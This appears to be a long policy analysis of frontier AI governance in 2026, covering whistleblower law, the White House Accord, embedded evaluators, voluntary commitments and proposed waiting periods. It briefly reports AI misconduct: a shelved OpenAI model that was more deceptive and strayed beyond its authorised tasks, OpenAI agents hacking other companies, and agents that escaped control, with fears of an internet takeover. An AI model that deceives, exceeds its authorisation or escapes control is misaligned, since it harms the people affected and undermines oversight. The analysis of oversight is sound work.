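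California's frontier AI law now prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously, update them on their report every month, and inform directors every quarter.

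California's whistleblower protection has gaps. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on a product team might have to rely on more general laws. It covers reports to managers and public authorities but not to journalists, and it does not seem to cover outside evaluators, because they work for someone else. The state's attorney general can seek fines when a developer breaks the law but has no special power to stop a launch.

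Since August 2026, EU law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. Congress does not appear to have passed a similar law, although Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025. Existing federal law protects staff of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public. It would cover them if they reported a false statement about safety in the company's filings, but not if they reported a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

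### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Pichai for Google and Huang for Nvidia.

The text, as reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

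- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
- **Internal checking:** A team with enough authority makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **Outside audit:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
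- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. The most useful part is that the auditors can report directly to independent directors, so a chief executive cannot decide alone what the board hears. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

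The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

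The promise to fix problems has no deadline, so a company could keep it by launching a model and fixing it afterwards. The four layers also let each company choose its own auditor and do not require it to publish the findings. A board committee may be weak where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who refuse a launch.

### Evaluators inside the company

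Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks, with a legal right to see their records. The regulator can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice, or remove its managers. But examiners can still miss problems. About 65 of them were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. Supervisors can also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

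Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given a team from METR access similar to that of employees. The six evaluators use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information. METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed information and whether its findings depend on that information.

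Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is less clear because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but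 would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, since publishing a faster training method could speed up the race. But the cuts also suit a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

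Even so, the access changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version of the same document was less certain and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public version would have had much less reason to disagree.

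OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Assessors can refuse a delay, but one that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to do so, and a warning held back until after a launch would be far less useful. Goodfire's independence is also complicated by a 2025 investment from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

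### Is the access still under company control?

According to Huamani and Chan, Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's work on AI, objected in September that independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments. A company that invites an evaluator in can also narrow the evaluator's task or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

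SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. In an older forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

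Anthropic has already given up some control. Less than two weeks after filing to sell its shares to the public, it let METR publish a disagreement about a warning threshold and say how much evidence was missing. Expelling METR now would attract attention and might alarm staff, customers and investors. This gives the evaluators some protection, but only if people notice and care.

The stronger reply to Tabassi is to change the law. Amodei proposed in November that embedded evaluators become one of five elements of American AI legislation. A law could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators, and a public body could choose and pay them. That would answer her objection, but until Congress passes such a law, she is right that the companies are in control.

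### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

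The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a leading company under heavy competitive pressure. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at about the same time, so a failed model would have been unwelcome. The White House Accord and the embedded assessors did not cause the decision, because both came later.

The decision is much weaker evidence that safety staff can stop a release their leaders want. Jain explained it in public, but it is unclear whether she or Altman made it, or whether Kolter's committee had to intervene. OpenAI's leaders also had commercial reasons to agree with the testers. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses, and two months earlier OpenAI's agents had embarrassed the company by hacking into other companies. Waiting also did OpenAI limited harm, since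 GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Basu cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings earlier in the year, months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If the report is accurate, staff raised serious concerns twice in one year and got a delay only the second time, after the accident. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be stronger evidence of the safety staff's power if Altman had wanted to release the model and they had stopped him.

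### What gives a check real power

Whether safety staff and outside evaluators can stop a release depends mostly on four things. They can object more safely if their jobs don't depend on the chief executive. Access lets them find a problem before the launch, and authority to stop the release lets them act on it. If their findings are published, the company has more to lose by ignoring them.

| Check | Who appoints it | Access | Can it stop a release? | Can it publish? |
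|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk function | Usually the chief executive | Wide | Only if the company gives it a veto | No |
| Internal audit | The board, often with management's advice | Wide | No, but it can alert the board | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | Mostly through OpenAI's staff | Yes | It keeps its proceedings confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Like an employee's | No | Yes, but Anthropic can remove confidential information |
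| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chose them | Within an agreed scope | No | Yes, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |
| Bank examiners | The government | A legal right | The regulator can order a bank to stop a practice | Usually not |

No check at an AI company has all four. OpenAI's committee has the most formal power over a release, but the public cannot see whether it uses that power. METR can tell the public about a problem at Anthropic but cannot make the company wait. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal authority but keep most of their findings secret.

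A company could combine these strengths without waiting for Congress. It could promise to delay a launch for 14 days if its embedded evaluators object in writing, while an independent board committee examines the objection. The release could then go ahead only if the committee voted for it and published its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker or a rival. The evaluators would not get a permanent veto, which would be hard to justify because no public authority has appointed them. But managers could no longer get around an objection by launching before anyone had time to stop them.

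## Whether firms can rely on one another's promises

A company that delays a launch because its evaluators object may lose customers to a rival that goes ahead. The company could accept the delay more easily if its rivals had promised to wait in the same circumstances and it had good reason to believe them. AI companies have made many promises about safety since 2018, but most are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

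### What makes a promise hold

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each firm gets 3 if both are cautious, and a firm that rushes while the other is cautious gets 4. Breaking a promise to be cautious is therefore worth 1. Suppose a firm that breaks its promise keeps this gain but pays a penalty if someone finds out. It does at least as well by keeping the promise when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ 1

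The penalty has to be at least 4 if the chance of detection is 25%, and at least 20 if the chance is 5%. It might be a fine, or the loss of customers and staff who cared about the promise.

AI companies do much of their work in secret, so others are unlikely to detect a broken promise. Customers can see when a company releases a model, but not how thoroughly the company tested it or whether the company is already using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

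Retaliation can replace a fine, but it takes time. Suppose the two firms compete in repeated rounds, and if one breaks its promise, the other stops being cautious for good. The firm that cheats gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile only if, after each round, there is at least a 50% chance that the contest will continue. If the other firm needs two rounds to notice, the cheating firm gets 4 twice, and the chance has to be at least 71%.

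Promises are even harder to rely on in a contest with a final winner. A firm that expects the next model to decide the contest has little reason to fear later retaliation. It also has more to gain from breaking its promise. If doing so would bring a lasting lead worth 50 instead of 1, and the chance of detection were 25%, the penalty would have to be 200 to offset the gain, and by then the winner might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

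In the assurance game, a believable promise is still enough, even if nobody can enforce it.

### Stepping aside and sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning matter less. OpenAI's 2018 charter could do this by promising to help a rival that is close to building AGI. The promise covers only safety-conscious projects whose values OpenAI shares, and it would typically apply once such a project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. If the leading developer believed this promise, it would have more room to be careful as it approached AGI.

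OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to building AGI and shares its values, so outsiders could hardly prove that it had broken its promise to stop competing and help. The promise also does not cover the case where several companies are equally close, which is when the race would be most dangerous. It could encourage a rival to hurry, since the first project to get close would receive the help. OpenAI is not publicly known to have acted on the promise.

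In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a contract promising to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Signing costs little in advance because such profits are unlikely, and a contract is easier to enforce than a public statement.

The clause would probably do more to spread wealth than to slow a race. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised to give away 20% of any profits above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would give away $160 billion and keep the other 92%. Losing the race would bother its rivals less only if they cared about the people who received the money. No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a cap on investors' returns with a similar purpose, but removed it in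 2025.

### Voluntary commitments since 2023

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. With several charitable donors, it set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. The forum suits cooperation that needs little enforcement, such as warning other members about a new kind of attack, because a company loses little by doing so. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a member for releasing a model too early.

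That same month, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection against theft of their models and public reports on what the models can do. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

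A zero in that study means that a company published no evidence, and some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But a rival deciding whether to rely on them would, like the researchers, have no published evidence of it.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific, and it is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework. Eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by November 2025. It is harder to tell whether companies follow the rest of the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental and maintained that it was honouring them.

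Companies sometimes report their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were small breaches, and admitting them makes the company's other reports more credible. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows that a company can rewrite a promise it finds hard to keep.

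California's frontier AI law makes some of these promises enforceable by letting the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. By the arithmetic above, that fine would not deter a company from a breach worth $100 million, even if the state were certain to find out. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises outside that framework. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance framework in May and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework.

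### Clauses that refer to rivals

Some developers have made their precautions depend partly on what others do. These are the main clauses in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google's of April 2026 and OpenAI's of April 2025:

| Developer | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
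| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | It must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Google | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | It may conclude that its own release adds little risk |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements |

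Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a model as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace all the company's researchers or help to double the pace of AI progress. The company promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has no close competitors, or if all its close competitors can show that they are careful. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. If Anthropic had three close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that it is careful, the chance that all three could do so would be only 51%. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

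Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company takes rivals' models into account when it judges whether people could misuse its own. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Even if this is true of every release, the combined risk can be serious. If ten companies each raise the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, together they raise it by ten.

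OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions on the clause. Before relaxing a requirement, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical level for cyberattacks.

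Clauses that let a company change course when a rival cheats can make an agreement more stable. They make it less risky for a company to promise to be careful, so more companies may be willing to promise. A rival also gains less by cheating if it expects the others to respond.

Promises that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival acts recklessly can cause an agreement to unravel. A company that never joined may release a dangerous model, one member may relax its safeguards in response, and the other members may then relax theirs in turn. Mistakes can have the same effect. If a company has a 5% chance of wrongly judging any one release by a rival to be reckless, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten releases. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts and announce any change should make such mistakes rarer. A rule for restoring the safeguards once the rival improved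 would also help.

Anthropic's second clause has the opposite effect, because it requires the company to be careful when its rivals are. If every developer adopted it, they would be in something like an assurance game. They could all settle on strong safeguards, or all stay with weak ones while each waited for evidence about the others.

### What became of the promise to pause

Some developers once promised to stop unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI's first framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set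 themselves.

Anthropic retained its promise to pause dangerous AI development when it rewrote its framework in October 2024, but dropped the promise in February 2026. The company wrote in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan told Time that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

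Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen. The company therefore gave up the promise before rivals had made it too burdensome to keep, because it expected that they would. Google DeepMind (2025) had made a related argument about security, that one developer's protections are worth much less to society if the others do not adopt them.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky responded that Anthropic had always been free to revise its framework, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One commenter on the piece objected that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start but had made it unconditional. Both points can be right, because a competitor that read the caveats had reason not to rely on the promise, while employees and the public could reasonably have taken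 it as firm.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, on which its remaining promises depend, and redefined it again in July. The threshold is hard to define, but a company that can move it has some control over when its promises take effect.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. A company can evidently pause without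 having promised to, but a pause that rivals don't expect gives them no reason to be more careful beforehand.

### From the staff letter to the September talks

In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees that followed in July, did not commit any company to slowing down.

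The only definite promise in Amodei's September plan was to admit embedded evaluators. He argued that coordinated limits on speed would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. He considered this urgent because he feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like the one that escaped at OpenAI could take over much of the internet.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He wrote that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Huamani and Chan reported. Musk and Hassabis also supported a slower pace. But this kind of support is hard to rely on, because nobody can accuse a company of going too fast if it has never said how fast it would go.

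The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have produced something more definite, but no agreed limit on the pace of AI has become public. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane compared the talks to the decades of cooperation on safety between competitors in aviation. Airlines do share information about dangerous incidents, but in their industry regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft and independent officials investigate crashes. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country should not set the limits for everyone. A promise between those laboratories would also not slow the companies they left out.

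OpenAI wants to combine action by companies and governments. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised detailed proposals on pacing. It then suggested a series of common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first limit should be or how to pass the check. Rivals are most likely to disagree on those details.

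### The waiting period

On 30 November Amodei outlined five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and a general duty to pace frontier development. The speed limit is meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

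Anthropic adopted a shorter wait immediately, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The promise is more precise than most because it has a length and a starting point. But Anthropic decides when training has ended and which research counts. The wait would also delay the company little if it would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway.

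Waiting to use a new model may delay a company's research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the new model lets the company do research 1.2 times as fast as the old one. If the company uses the old model for another 14 days, it does as much work as it could have done in 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses a little over two days. A 60-day wait would set it back ten days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with an AI model only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but both are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. The mathematician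 Olle Häggström had already criticised Amodei's plan in September, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The difference between 14 and 60 days still gives some idea of how much longer a wait Anthropic will accept if its rivals have to accept it too.

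### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

A law could supply the detection and the penalties that a voluntary promise lacks. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and it was weaker in several ways than what Amodei had asked for in public:

| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's public proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them | Mandatory testing (June); auditing and embedded evaluators (November) |
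| Stopping a model | The department must persuade a federal court | Government should be able to block dangerous models (June) |
| Automated AI research | Some provisions on its risks | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and wider pacing (November) |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | States free to go further in most areas (November) |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators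 who found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Lenient audits would make a broken rule harder to detect. If the chance of detection fell from 25% to 10%, the penalty in the earlier example would have to rise from 4 to 10. A court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving it available.

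Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and that OpenAI supports. But he preferred Anthropic's provisions on security, models that escape control, and automated AI research.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft followed a policy framework the company had published in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing that month. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the government. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks later Amodei wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted with approval, that federal law should mainly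 set a minimum standard. A revised bill would show whether Anthropic is asking Congress for such a law.

### What outsiders can check

By early December 2026, the companies had said a good deal more about pacing than they had done, and outsiders could verify only part of what they had done:

| Said | Done | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX support a slower pace | No common limit is publicly known | Nothing, until there is a limit to check |
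| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working together on safety | Several weeks of talks by mid-September | OpenAI confirmed the talks, but no terms are public |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | The rule applies to future models | METR could check internal records if its access continues |
| Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model | The delay was under way in November | METR could check this too, but the public cannot |
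| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI reports that it did so | Its embedded assessors could check this if it falls within their agreed scope |
| OpenAI wants common limits on capability | It published how its models' scores on one measure had changed | The public can see the scores, but rivals would have to publish comparable ones |

OpenAI's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Comparable figures of this kind from each company could help rivals see whether everyone was slowing down. The companies would need to use the same text and method, and someone would have to check that each was reporting its best model and not an older one.

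Anthropic's claims are the easiest to test because METR already works inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers October, before the delays, so it cannot show whether they had any effect. METR could repeat the estimate in the spring and compare the two. It could also report whether Anthropic had observed every 14-day wait, which the company could let it publish without revealing how it trains its models.

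A company that wanted its rivals to rely on such a promise could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the promise. Suppose ignoring a 60-day wait would be worth $1 billion to a developer. If embedded evaluators had an 80% chance of noticing, the developer could deposit $1.25 billion with an independent trustee and lose it if they reported a breach. If the chance were only 25%, the deposit would have to be $4 billion. Each company could make its own arrangement with a trustee, but a joint scheme would carry the antitrust risk discussed earlier. Even a deposit of this size would not restrain a developer that expected one more model to win the race outright.
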